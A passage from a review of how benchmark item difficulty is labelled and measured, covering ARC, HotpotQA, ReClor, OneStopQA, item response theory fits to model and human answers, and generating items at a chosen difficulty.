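A difficulty label based on the failures of two programs from 2018 may become less informative as systems change. The table compares systems on both sets. The last three are small language models, with scores from *Arkios* (2026), a paper about a small English-Nepali model.

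| System | Easy | Challenge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program that defined the sets | 74.5 | 1.0 | 73.5 |
| Same program, science collection | 62.6 | 20.3 | 42.3 |
| DGEM, a neural system, 2018 | 59.0 | 27.1 | 31.9 |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 36.2 | 27.0 | 9.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, 2023 | 57 | 26 | 31 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, 2024 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| OLMo-1B, 2024 | 57 | 31 | 26 |

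Among the systems tested in 2018, the gap between Easy Set and Challenge Set scores was widest for those that resembled the algorithms used to filter the questions. DGEM began with a similar search, which Clark and colleagues thought partly explained its poor Challenge Set score. TableILP used no such search and had a much smaller gap, though its tables covered few topics and it did poorly on both sets.

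The small language models don't search for sentences, yet their scores on Easy and Challenge questions differ by 25 to 31 points. The labels therefore capture something that still made questions harder five or six years later, possibly because these models learn from web text, where the words of an Easy question and its answer often occur together. The second program looked for the same pattern. The Arkios model scored about 73% on the Easy Set when given ten worked examples, and 43% in an earlier test on 500 Challenge questions.

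The gap between Easy and Challenge accuracy has to be much smaller for stronger models. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, answered 90.6% of 500 Challenge questions correctly, so its accuracy on Easy questions could be at most 9.4 points higher.

Some larger models in the same evaluation did far worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 38.4%, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 27.4%, which is close to chance. They probably failed to give their answers in the expected form, since models this strong should do better on school science questions. A low score on a "hard" subset can therefore result from the test procedure.

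Recent evaluations often use only the Challenge Set, which hides the gap. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) does this and presents the set as a "reasoning-intensive" benchmark. Some Challenge questions do require reasoning, but the filter selected them because two programs that could not reason had failed on them, and it would also select a question about an obscure fact.

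### Failure of a trained system: HotpotQA

HotpotQA assigns its three difficulty labels by two different rules. For the easy label, Yang and colleagues sampled three to ten questions from each of the busiest crowd workers, who together wrote more than 70% of the dataset. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions could be answered from just one paragraph, they labelled all of that worker's questions easy, which gave 18,089 easy questions. The label depends on who wrote the question, so a true two-step question is also labelled easy if nearly all of its writer's sampled questions needed only one paragraph.

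HotpotQA divided 94,690 of its questions into medium and hard by testing a 2018 question-answering system on them. The system was trained on two thirds of the questions and tested on the other third, and this was repeated until every question had been tested. The 56,814 questions (60%) that the system answered correctly and with high confidence became medium, and the other 37,876 became hard.

Yang and colleagues judged that 93.3% of the medium questions and 92.0% of the development set, which contains only hard questions, are multi-hop. The mix of reasoning types differs more. Questions that ask for something meeting two conditions make up 32.0% of the medium questions and 15.0% of the development set. A system that does better on medium questions may just be good at this type of question.

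The difference between medium and hard questions also depends on how much text the system has to search. The baseline received ten paragraphs, including the two it needed. Yang and colleagues found that when a system has to search all of Wikipedia, the right paragraphs are about as hard to find for medium questions as for hard ones.

The "hard" label covers every question that the baseline did not answer both correctly and confidently, so it can include questions that the baseline answered correctly. After training on the easy, medium and hard questions together, the same kind of system answered 45.5% of the hard test questions exactly, with an F1 of 59.0. Crowd workers reached an F1 of 91.4 on a sample of hard questions, so most of these questions were not hard for people. A year later, even Min and colleagues' single-paragraph system scored higher than this baseline.

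Yang and colleagues put only hard questions into the development and test sets, so users of the benchmark rarely see the easy and medium labels. Comparing the levels requires using questions from the training set, which many systems have already been trained on.

### Answering from the options alone: ReClor

Some benchmark builders call a question easy if a system can answer it without seeing the whole item. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applied this rule to logical reasoning questions from the GMAT and LSAT, two American graduate admission tests. Each item has a short argument, a question about it and four options.

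Yu and colleagues trained five language models to choose an answer from the options alone. They trained each model four times from different random starting points, and labelled a test question EASY if any of the five models got it right all four times. They labelled 440 questions EASY and the other 560 HARD.

Models can succeed by using accidental patterns in the answer options. In the training set, options containing the word "motive" were correct 65% of the time, compared with an expected 25%, and correct options were slightly longer than wrong ones.

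Requiring four correct answers in a row was meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random gets a given question right four times with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. But this assumes the four attempts are independent, and four copies of one model, trained on the same questions, probably tend to pick the same options even when guessing. More than 0.39% of the questions may therefore have been labeled EASY by luck.

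The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two subsets:

| Test-taker | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, the first model of that name | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| RoBERTa Large, options only | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa Large, whole item | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| RoBERTa Large, whole item, after training on RACE | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Giving RoBERTa the argument and the question raised its score by 6 points on the EASY questions and by more than 17 on the HARD ones. A high EASY score is therefore weak evidence of logical reasoning.

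The students did better on the HARD questions than on the EASY ones. Ten students answered ten questions each, and the percentages match 24 correct answers out of 42 EASY questions and 39 out of 58 HARD ones, so the difference could easily be chance. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that HARD questions are harder for people. An EASY question has patterns in its options that reveal the answer, but its argument may be as difficult as any in the HARD subset.

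Later papers sometimes describe the split more broadly. *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension* (2024) correctly explains how the two subsets differ, but says the split is meant to evaluate question difficulty. A reader who sees only the two scores could easily conclude that the HARD questions need more complicated logic.

### Two heuristics on twelve datasets

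Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) had already applied a similar idea to 12 reading datasets in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* In one of their examples, the question is when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, so a system can answer from the word "When" alone.

They called a question hard if it met two conditions:

1. A baseline system scored nothing on it when it saw only the first two words of the question.
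2. The answer was not in the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

All other questions were easy. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for six of the datasets. ARC has no passages, so the researchers used textbook passages.

| Dataset | Share labelled hard | Score on all questions | Score on hard questions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.7% | 67.9 | 38.7 | near 0 |
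| NewsQA | 30.0% | 40.2 | 27.9 | near 0 |
| RACE | 58.8% | 42.7 | 23.5 | 25 |
| MCTest | 62.4% | 34.3 | 4.3 | 25 |
| ARC Easy Set | 53.9% | 43.9 | 20.6 | 25 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 66.4% | 30.1 | 15.6 | 25 |

Two labelling rules can rate the difficulty of the same questions differently. One set of heuristics labels more than half of ARC's Easy Set as hard and a third of its Challenge Set as easy.

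The low scores on the hard subsets come partly from the rule that defines them, which removes every question the baseline answered correctly from the question's first two words. On MCTest, a set of questions about children's stories, the baseline scored 34.3% with the full question and 33.9% with only the first two words, so it was making little use of the question. Such a system will often give the same answer either way, so the rule leaves few questions that it answers correctly. This explains how it could score 4.3% on the hard subset, where random guessing would score 25%. A system that tended to choose different answers would not have the same disadvantage.

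To see whether hard questions needed more skill, Sugawara and colleagues labelled 720 questions by hand, 30 from each subset of each dataset, without knowing which subset a question came from. In 10 of the 12 datasets, simple word matching was more common in the easy subset and questions that needed background knowledge were more common in the hard one. On SQuAD, word matching accounted for 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones, while 23% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones needed knowledge. Reasoning over several sentences was also more common among hard questions in 10 datasets, but not in SQuAD.

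So the heuristics did separate questions, at least roughly, by the skills they need, but they also put faulty questions in the hard subsets. In the ARC Easy Set, the passage did not contain enough information to answer 9 of the 30 hard questions, compared with 1 of the 30 easy ones. In the multi-hop dataset WikiHop, 13 of the 30 hard questions had this problem.

Sugawara and colleagues warned against using their hard subsets as a new benchmark, since removing the questions that their heuristics catch could introduce new biases. They wanted benchmark builders to consider the heuristics when collecting questions. This is sensible, because at that stage a builder can still rewrite a question that asks for a date if its passage contains only one possible date.

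### Rewriting the text: OneStopQA

Under all these rules, the easy and hard subsets contain different questions. Berzak and colleagues avoided this in OneStopQA, a dataset introduced in *STARC*. They used 30 *Guardian* articles in three versions each: the original (Advanced) and two that professional editors had simplified for learners of English (Intermediate and Elementary). They wrote 486 questions that a reader can answer from any version, which gives 1,458 question-paragraph pairs. As with the matched pairs of QA4MRE, the question and answer options stay the same, so a difference in score should come from the text.

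Advanced paragraphs average 139 words and Elementary ones 112, and by a standard readability formula they require about 10 and 7 years of schooling. In one Advanced paragraph, a 1961 convention is "the framework that governs international drugs policy", and in the Elementary version it is "the agreement that controls international drugs policy". Both wordings support the same answer about the convention's purpose.

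The difficulty level of the paragraphs had a small effect on accuracy. RoBERTa Large scored 86.0% on Elementary paragraphs, 85.4% on Intermediate and 86.4% on Advanced. Crowd workers scored 81.7% on Elementary and 79.7% on Advanced. Students in the laboratory scored 96.3% and 94.4%, a difference of two answers out of 108.

The small effect of reading level is partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. In a pilot test, they looked for questions where the share of readers choosing some option differed by more than 30 percentage points between the Elementary and Advanced versions, and revised them so that they would not suit one level more than the other. Revising these questions tends to reduce the measured effect of reading level. The researchers also revised questions that more than 95% of readers answered correctly.

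Simplification may also have helped less because a reader needs only part of a paragraph to answer. Given only the words containing the essential information, RoBERTa scored 89.3% on Elementary and 85.8% on Advanced. This 3.5-point gap is in the expected direction but still small.

Level names are not comparable across datasets. OneStopQA's Elementary texts have longer sentences on average than RACE's high-school passages and score as slightly harder on the readability formula. Yet the laboratory students answered 96.3% of the Elementary questions correctly, compared with 82.2% of the high-school ones.

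## Measuring difficulty from test-takers' answers

School grades, reading levels and the failures of a single program are indirect measures of an item's difficulty. Benchmark builders can measure difficulty directly by giving the items to many test-takers and recording who gets each one right. The failure rate, the share of test-takers who get an item wrong, is the obvious summary of these results, but it depends as much on the test-takers as on the item.

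The share of candidates who answer a question correctly can be a misleading measure of difficulty when candidates of different ability answer different questions. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension*, looked at 448 Cambridge English exam questions from four levels, from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced). For each question they had this share and an estimate of difficulty that allows for the candidates' ability. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.92 to 0.97 within each of the three lower levels and 0.80 within C2. With all four levels pooled it fell to 0.72, because stronger candidates take the harder exams. A C2 question that most C2 candidates get right can look easier than a B1 question that many B1 candidates miss, even if it is harder.

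### Ability and difficulty on one scale

IRT avoids this by estimating ability and difficulty together. In its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability θ and every item has a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer depends only on the difference:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below.

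Test-takers with abilities 0 and 1 answer an item of difficulty b = 1 correctly with probabilities 0.27 and 0.50, so a pool with equal numbers of each gets 38% right. Test-takers with abilities 2 and 3 answer the same item correctly with probabilities 0.73 and 0.88, and their pool gets 81% right. If the weaker pool got 81% right on another item, that item's difficulty would be −1. Two items with the same 81% pass rate can therefore differ in difficulty by two units when different pools answered them.

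Other versions add parameters for each item. The two-parameter version has a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With a = 2, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 12% for a test-taker one unit below. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of the test-taker's ability.

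The three-parameter version also allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the chance that a test-taker with very low ability gets the item right. This matters for multiple-choice tests. If the item with b = 1 had four options and c = 0.25, the weaker pool would get 54% right instead of 38%, and a fit that ignored guessing would put the item's difficulty at about 0.3.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth parameter, d, called feasibility, which is the highest success rate that even a very able test-taker can reach. The formula becomes P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

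### From a table of answers to difficulties

The raw material is a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a right or wrong answer in each cell. At the start, nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a standard way to find both:

1. Start from rough abilities, based on the answers.
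2. Hold the abilities fixed, and choose the item parameters that make the recorded answers most probable.
3. Hold the item parameters fixed, and do the same for the abilities.
4. Fix the zero and the unit of the scale, and repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

Step 4 is necessary because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences θ − b unchanged. A difficulty of 1 from one fit therefore can't be compared with a difficulty of 1 from another, unless the two fits share some test-takers or items.

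In the one-parameter version, the best difficulty for an item in step 2 is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Suppose a test-taker with ability 0 gets an item right 27 times out of 100, and one with ability 1 gets it right 50 times out of 100. The difficulty b must then satisfy 100σ(0 − b) + 100σ(1 − b) = 77, which gives b ≈ 1.

This equation uses only the total of 77. If the weaker test-taker had got 50 right and the stronger one 27, the fitted difficulty would still be 1, although the item would look faulty. Detecting the reversal requires the discrimination parameter. Because only the total matters, when every test-taker attempts every item, the one-parameter version ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them.

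Sun and colleagues chose IRT because an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models are that solve or miss it. Their main fits cannot capture this for benchmarks without multiple-choice options. Each model attempted every item equally often, so only the total number of correct answers affected an item's estimated difficulty. The fits still provide the spacing between items that their measures need.

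### Testing step counts and grades

Researchers can use measured difficulties to check the proxies. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how language models did on standard tests. They fitted the one-parameter version to each of six datasets, using answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. As a check, they tested newer models that were not in the record, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

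They then compared the fitted difficulties with features that people often use as signs of difficulty:

| Proxy | Dataset | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH, harder mathematics problems | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

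The correlations of 0.56 and 0.49 are the highest found for any proxy on any dataset. A rank correlation of 0.49 means that step count accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the difficulty ranking. Step count should work best on datasets like GSM8K, where the steps are mostly simple arithmetic and resemble one another. It does not predict difficulty in MATH, where one step may be a routine simplification and another the idea that solves the problem.

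School grade was no better as a proxy for difficulty. On the ARC science questions, grade, expert ratings and two scales of cognitive demand all had weak positive correlations with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, most of the proxies had correlations that were near zero or negative.

Kordi and colleagues compared models' answers with proxies for human difficulty, not with people's answers. Their data therefore support a narrower claim than their conclusion that language models and people find different things difficult. Step count may be a poor guide to difficulty for people as well as for models.

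Raina and Gales trained a classifier to predict the level of questions in RACE++, which adds college questions to RACE's middle-school and high-school ones. As a proxy for difficulty, they combined the classifier's three probabilities into a score, counting middle school as 0, high school as 0.5 and college as 1. A question with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would score 0.55. On all 658 questions in the Cambridge set, this score had a rank correlation of 0.39 with their difficulty for human candidates.

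School level therefore gives some indication of how difficult a question is for people, but it accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the classifier's mistakes, or from differences between Chinese school exams and Cambridge ones. The Cambridge levels are also an imperfect guide to question difficulty. Average difficulty is lowest at B1 and highest at C2, but the ranges overlap substantially.

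### Asking language models how hard an item is

Language models could be a cheaper way to estimate how hard an item will be for people, if their estimates are accurate. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 did poorly at this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, and other studies mostly report similar results.

Raina and Gales found that GPT-3.5 estimated the difficulty of Cambridge questions better by comparing them than by rating them individually. When it rated each question from 1 to 10, the average of 250 ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with measured difficulty. When it chose the harder question in each pair, the number of times it judged a question harder than 250 others had a correlation of 0.40, despite a marked bias towards the first question in each pair. Averaging the rankings from the comparisons and the level classifier raised the correlation to 0.44, so the two methods seem to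 capture partly different information.

Stronger models are not necessarily better at this. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, used 1,443 reading and writing items from a college admission test, each with a known level of easy, medium or hard. The table shows how four models labelled the 65 hard items in the test set, as percentages:

| Model | Labelled easy | Labelled medium | Labelled hard |
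|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 57 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 38 | 5 |

GPT-5 labelled none of the hard items as hard, and GPT-5.4 labelled three of them correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is a curse of knowledge, in which a model that finds an item easy fails to predict that students will struggle with it. Telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student improved its labels considerably, but such role-play made little difference for most models.

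The main measure of agreement is the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Calling a hard item easy counts four times as much against a model as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 reached 0.58, the best result for a model given only instructions. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on about 1,000 labelled items, reached 0.63, and a simple classifier using only linguistic features such as readability reached 0.55. With 217 test items, these differences may not be reliable. GPT-4.1's score dropped to 0.45 when the researchers changed only the setting that controls how random its answers are.

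Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models estimate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. The exam's organisers publish difficulties from a three-parameter fit to students' answers, and the researchers converted these to a scale from 1 to 10. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations between estimated and published difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Every model underestimated difficulty, OpenAI's o3 by about three points.

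Adding a constant to a model's ratings corrects most of the underestimate, but it cannot fix the poor ranking. Measuring only the size of the errors can hide this problem. Giving every question the average difficulty produced smaller errors than any of the models did. Llama 3's errors came closest to that baseline, yet its rank correlation was just 0.10.

Brant and colleagues also told four of the models which country the students came from, but the ratings changed only slightly and inconsistently. An item's difficulty depends on who answers it, so ratings that barely respond to this information are hard to tie to any particular group of students. A model's ratings may be good enough to sort draft items before a trial, but they cannot replace the trial.

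### Twenty-five benchmarks on a difficulty scale

Once every item has a measured difficulty, the spread of a whole benchmark becomes visible. A different mix of easy and hard items can reverse the order of two systems as well as change the distance between them. Suppose system B is 5 points worse than system A on easy items and 20 points better on hard ones. If 90% of the items are easy, B's score differs from A's by

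0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 20 = −2.5 points,

and B ranks below A. If half the items are easy, the difference is

0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 20 = +7.5 points,

and B ranks above A. The two systems tie when 80% of the items are easy.

Sun and colleagues' first measure, the mismatch, is the average distance that a benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match a target spread. For an even spread, it is the average absolute difference between the i-th lowest difficulty among the n items and the target position (i − ½)/n. For example, four items with difficulties 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 have target positions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The differences are 0.125, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.125, so the mismatch is 0.19.

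They prove that the mismatch between a benchmark's spread of difficulty and the target spread limits how far the benchmark can distort a comparison of two systems. The gap between the systems' benchmark scores differs from their gap under the target spread by at most L times the mismatch, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the difficulty scale.

The example with systems A and B reaches this limit. Suppose the easy items have difficulty 0.2 and the hard ones 0.8. The difference between the systems changes by 25 points as difficulty rises by 0.6, so L is about 42 points per unit of difficulty. Going from 90% easy items to 50% moves 40% of the items by 0.6, a mismatch of 0.24. The limit is L × 0.24, or 10 points, which is exactly how much the difference between the systems changes, from −2.5 to +7.5.

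The second measure is the largest gap, the widest stretch of the scale without any items. In the example with four items, it is 0.7. If a system improves only within a stretch narrower than the largest gap, in the worst case no statistical test on that benchmark can detect the improvement, however many times the system takes the benchmark. Real improvements rarely stop so abruptly at the ends of a stretch, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

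The table gives the results for nine of the 25 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval, programming | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23, competition mathematics | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24, competition mathematics | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AIME26, competition mathematics | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
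| BBH logical deduction, 3 objects | 250 | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| BBH logical deduction, 5 objects | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| BBH logical deduction, 7 objects | 250 | 0.077 | 0.059 |

Eight of the 25 had a gap of at least 0.10 and ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10, but only HumanEval had both. The 0.10 cut-off is a convention, and the estimated mismatch typically has an uncertainty of about 0.011, so the five-object set, with a mismatch of 0.099, could fall on either side of the cut-off.

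Small benchmarks almost always have large gaps. Thirty items placed at random on the scale would leave a largest gap of about 0.13 on average, so a gap like AIME26's 0.119 is not a sign of careless design in a 30-item test. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer. HumanEval and the five-object set are different, because they have enough items that random placement would leave a largest gap of only about 0.03. Sun and colleagues correctly reply that a gap hides improvement whatever its cause, and they use a method called BenchFill to generate new items that fill such gaps.

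The three BBH sets come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ask a system to work out the order of three, five or seven objects from clues. The number of objects is a measure of complexity much like a step count, but the table does not show whether seven-object items are harder than three-object ones, or by how much. Sun and colleagues fitted each set separately and rescaled its difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so the hardest item in each set has difficulty 1. A single fit to all 750 items would put them on one scale, and it is possible because the same 12 models answered all three sets.

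The stretching also makes both measures depend on the two most extreme items. If no model solves an item, the answers set no upper limit on its difficulty. The fit gives it a finite value only because Sun and colleagues assume in advance that difficulties follow a bell curve. That assumption therefore helps determine the length of the scale and the size of every gap on it.

### How much the difficulties depend on the pool

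For 21 of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used the same 12 language models, ranging from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) to Qwen3.5 (397 billion). For the other four, which test agents, they used published results of 15 to 66 commercial models.

To see whether 12 models were enough, they refitted the difficulties with each model left out in turn. On every benchmark, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. The lowest single correlation was 0.91, for the three-object BBH set, so no single model determines the results. But each new fit kept 11 of the 12 models, so this does not show what would happen with a different kind of pool. On easy items, most failures come from the weakest models, so the lower end of the scale mainly describes what is easy for systems like SmolLM2.

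Testing the same models more often doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues gave each item to each model up to 32 times, which makes that model's success rate more precise. But Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated answers from one model do not add independent test-takers. In their simulations, the error in an item's estimated difficulty shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving the error takes four times as many test-takers. Leaderboards have thousands of entries, but many are variants of the same few models and tend to make the same mistakes.

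Having too few hard items can be as much of a problem as having too few models. Zhou and colleagues fitted the four-parameter version to 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the abilities of top models such as DeepSeek-V3 were well above 3. In the one-parameter version, a system with ability 3 would get an item of difficulty 1 right 88% of the time, so such items provide little information about the best systems' abilities. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the fit estimates four parameters for each item from only 12 models' answers. If most of the models miss an item, the fit can give it either a high difficulty or a low feasibility, and so few answers may not be enough to determine which is right.

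Ability estimates also depend on the test procedure. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. One leaderboard records the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, and the other records whether its answer was right. Estimated abilities were generally higher on the second. When they converted the probabilities into answers by taking each model's most probable option, the average accuracies became much closer. A combined fit therefore has to allow for how each leaderboard recorded the answers, or differences in procedure will be mistaken for differences in ability.

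### One scale for everything

The IRT versions above give each test-taker a single ability. Under any of them, a system with higher ability is at least as likely as its rival to get each item right. They therefore rule out a system like System B, which was worse on easy items and better on hard ones. Sun and colleagues warn about such changes in ranking, but the formula behind their difficulty scale does not allow them. Their difficulties may still be useful as an approximate ordering of items, but a change in ranking would be a sign that a single ability is not enough.

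The ranking of two models can change with item difficulty. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains six datasets with a difficulty score for every item. The scores in its chess dataset come from the results of human players. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Claude 3 Opus on the simpler puzzles but worse on the more complex ones. Claude's accuracy even stopped falling as the puzzles became harder for people. Ding and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen more chess in training.

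Sun and colleagues also tested formulas with more parameters. Adding a discrimination parameter was worth the extra complexity for only four of the 25 benchmarks, and those four fits had numerical problems. They also tried two or three abilities per model on the 15 smaller benchmarks, but 28 of the 30 fits did not settle on stable values. They conclude that the one-parameter version is the most reliable choice for their data. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure a single skill, because 12 models may be too few test-takers to tell two abilities apart.

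The one-parameter version looks less adequate when there are far more models. Takayama and Shimizu fitted the two-parameter version to MMLU answers from about 6,500 models, one subject at a time. Discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items, meaning that stronger models did no better on them than weaker ones. The same was true of 58 of the 100 college mathematics items, but of only 5 of the 193 items on high school government and politics. Most of these models had to choose an option without working through the problem, so they may have been guessing on many mathematics items.

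An item with zero discrimination has no meaningful difficulty, because no level of ability makes a right answer more likely. The one-parameter version would still assign it a difficulty. Builders should therefore check discrimination before using measured difficulties, and set aside the items that fail.

### Whether models' answers can replace people's

Collecting human answers is slow and expensive, while leaderboards offer millions of model answers for free. Sugawara and Tsugita nevertheless argue that only human responses can tie an IRT score to the ability a test targets. Easy2Hard-Bench allows a partial test of this claim, because Ding and colleagues based the difficulties in three of its datasets on the answers of thousands of models.

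They showed people pairs of items from these datasets and asked which was harder. For each pair, they compared the majority view of five people with the order of the difficulties fitted to models' answers. The two agreed on 94% of pairs for GSM8K (arithmetic problems), 74% for ARC and 73% for Winogrande (commonsense reasoning). Chance would give 50%.

Three things weaken this evidence. People judged which item was harder but did not have to solve either, and even teachers can be wrong about what students find difficult. Many participants said they could not easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs, so some of the disagreement may be noise in their judgements. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding and colleagues chose the models for the fit so that their difficulty rankings matched human judgements as closely as possible. If the same kind of judgement served as the test, some of the agreement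 comes from that choice of models.

Direct comparisons with human results are mixed. Park and others (2024), whose work Wang and colleagues review, fitted the one-parameter version to the answers of 65 language models, and the resulting difficulties correlated at only 0.35 with those from human test data. Liu and others, whom Brant and colleagues cite, found a high correlation when they combined sufficiently diverse models. The choice of models seems to make a large difference, and without human data there is no way to know which choice is right.

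Whether to estimate item difficulty from models' answers or from students' answers depends on the claim that a benchmark has to support. For comparing language models, difficulties estimated from models' answers are more relevant, since they show which items separate those systems. Claiming that a system reads as well as a B2 student requires items whose difficulty was estimated from students' answers. The Cambridge and ENEM questions have such difficulties, but most of the main benchmarks for language models do not.

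## Writing items to a chosen difficulty

Measured difficulties show at which difficulty levels a test has too few items, but the missing items still have to be written. Researchers have tried several ways of producing items at a chosen difficulty, all using a program to write or revise the text. It is fairly easy to check whether the new items are harder, but less easy to tell whether the added difficulty comes from the target skill or from something else, such as rarer words or bigger numbers.

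Gao, Bing and colleagues (2018), in *Difficulty Controllable Generation of Reading Comprehension Questions*, started from SQuAD's existing questions and had two question-answering systems attempt each one. They labelled a question easy if both systems were right and hard if both were wrong, and dropped the rest. Three annotators rated the difficulty of samples of the questions from 1 to 3, giving the easy ones an average of 1.90 and the hard ones 2.52.

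The researchers then trained a question generator on the labelled questions. It takes a sentence, an answer from that sentence and a difficulty label, and writes a question to match. One feature it uses is the distance between the answer and the words that the question shares with the sentence. In the original questions, this distance averages 7.7 words for easy questions and 9.7 for hard ones. For example, if a sentence says that oxygen has "atomic number 8", a question about the atomic number is easy because those words are right next to the answer.

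Annotators rated the difficulty of the generated easy questions at 1.84 on average and the hard ones at 2.26. They judged that 76% of the easy questions asked about the intended answer, but only 64% of the hard ones did. A system that answers an off-target question sensibly is still marked wrong, so some of the added difficulty comes from faulty questions. For a sentence about the electric guitar, the generator's hard question was "what is a solo lead instrument?", which many other instruments would answer equally well.

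### Suggestions from a model, decisions from a person

Under their question about difficulty control, Sugawara and Tsugita list two projects in which a language model drafts the text of items and a person decides what to keep.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, asked crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. The worker highlighted an answer in the passage and a language model suggested a question, which the worker could accept, edit or reject. In some versions, the worker also earned a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering system got wrong. The researchers tried several ways of choosing which suggestions to show, including starting with the questions that the question-answering system answered worst.

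The table shows how often workers produced a valid question that the system answered incorrectly, and how long they worked per success. The last two rows use suggestions that the system answered badly.

| Collection method | Valid questions that beat the system | Time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Worker alone, no bonus | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
| Worker alone, with bonus | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Bonus and suggested questions | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
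| Bonus, suggested questions and suggested answers | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

The suggestions made workers much better at beating the system, but they raise difficulty without controlling it. Nobody chooses a target difficulty, and more than nine in ten questions still fail to beat the system. The method also doesn't record why the system failed, and workers may use any source of difficulty, as Bowman and Dahl's objection to adversarial filtering would predict. In Adversarial NLI, a dataset that other researchers collected by asking workers to fool models, an estimated 58% of examples needed outside knowledge, although the task is about what one text implies.

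That estimate appears in the paper on the other project. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They built their dataset in five steps:

1. Train a model on an existing dataset and record its confidence in the correct label after each round of training. Select the quarter of the examples for which this confidence varied most.
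2. For each selected example, find the four examples with the same label that the trained model represents most similarly.
3. Give all five to the language model GPT-3 and have it write new examples of the same kind.
4. Keep the half of the new examples on which the trained model's predictions varied most between rounds.
5. Have two crowd workers label each remaining example, and revise or discard it if necessary.

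The groups in step 2 often share a reasoning pattern. In one group, the premise is that each part has a 5% probability of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 produced a new pair in which 1% of the seats were vacant and 99% were occupied. Both pairs require the same reasoning about complements, so the method can change the subject while keeping the skill roughly constant.

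GPT-3 did not always copy the pattern, though. The starting examples had equal numbers of each label, but workers judged only 15% of the new ones to be contradictions. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3 had more trouble with abstract patterns than with simple transformations. Workers revised only 3.5% of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset.

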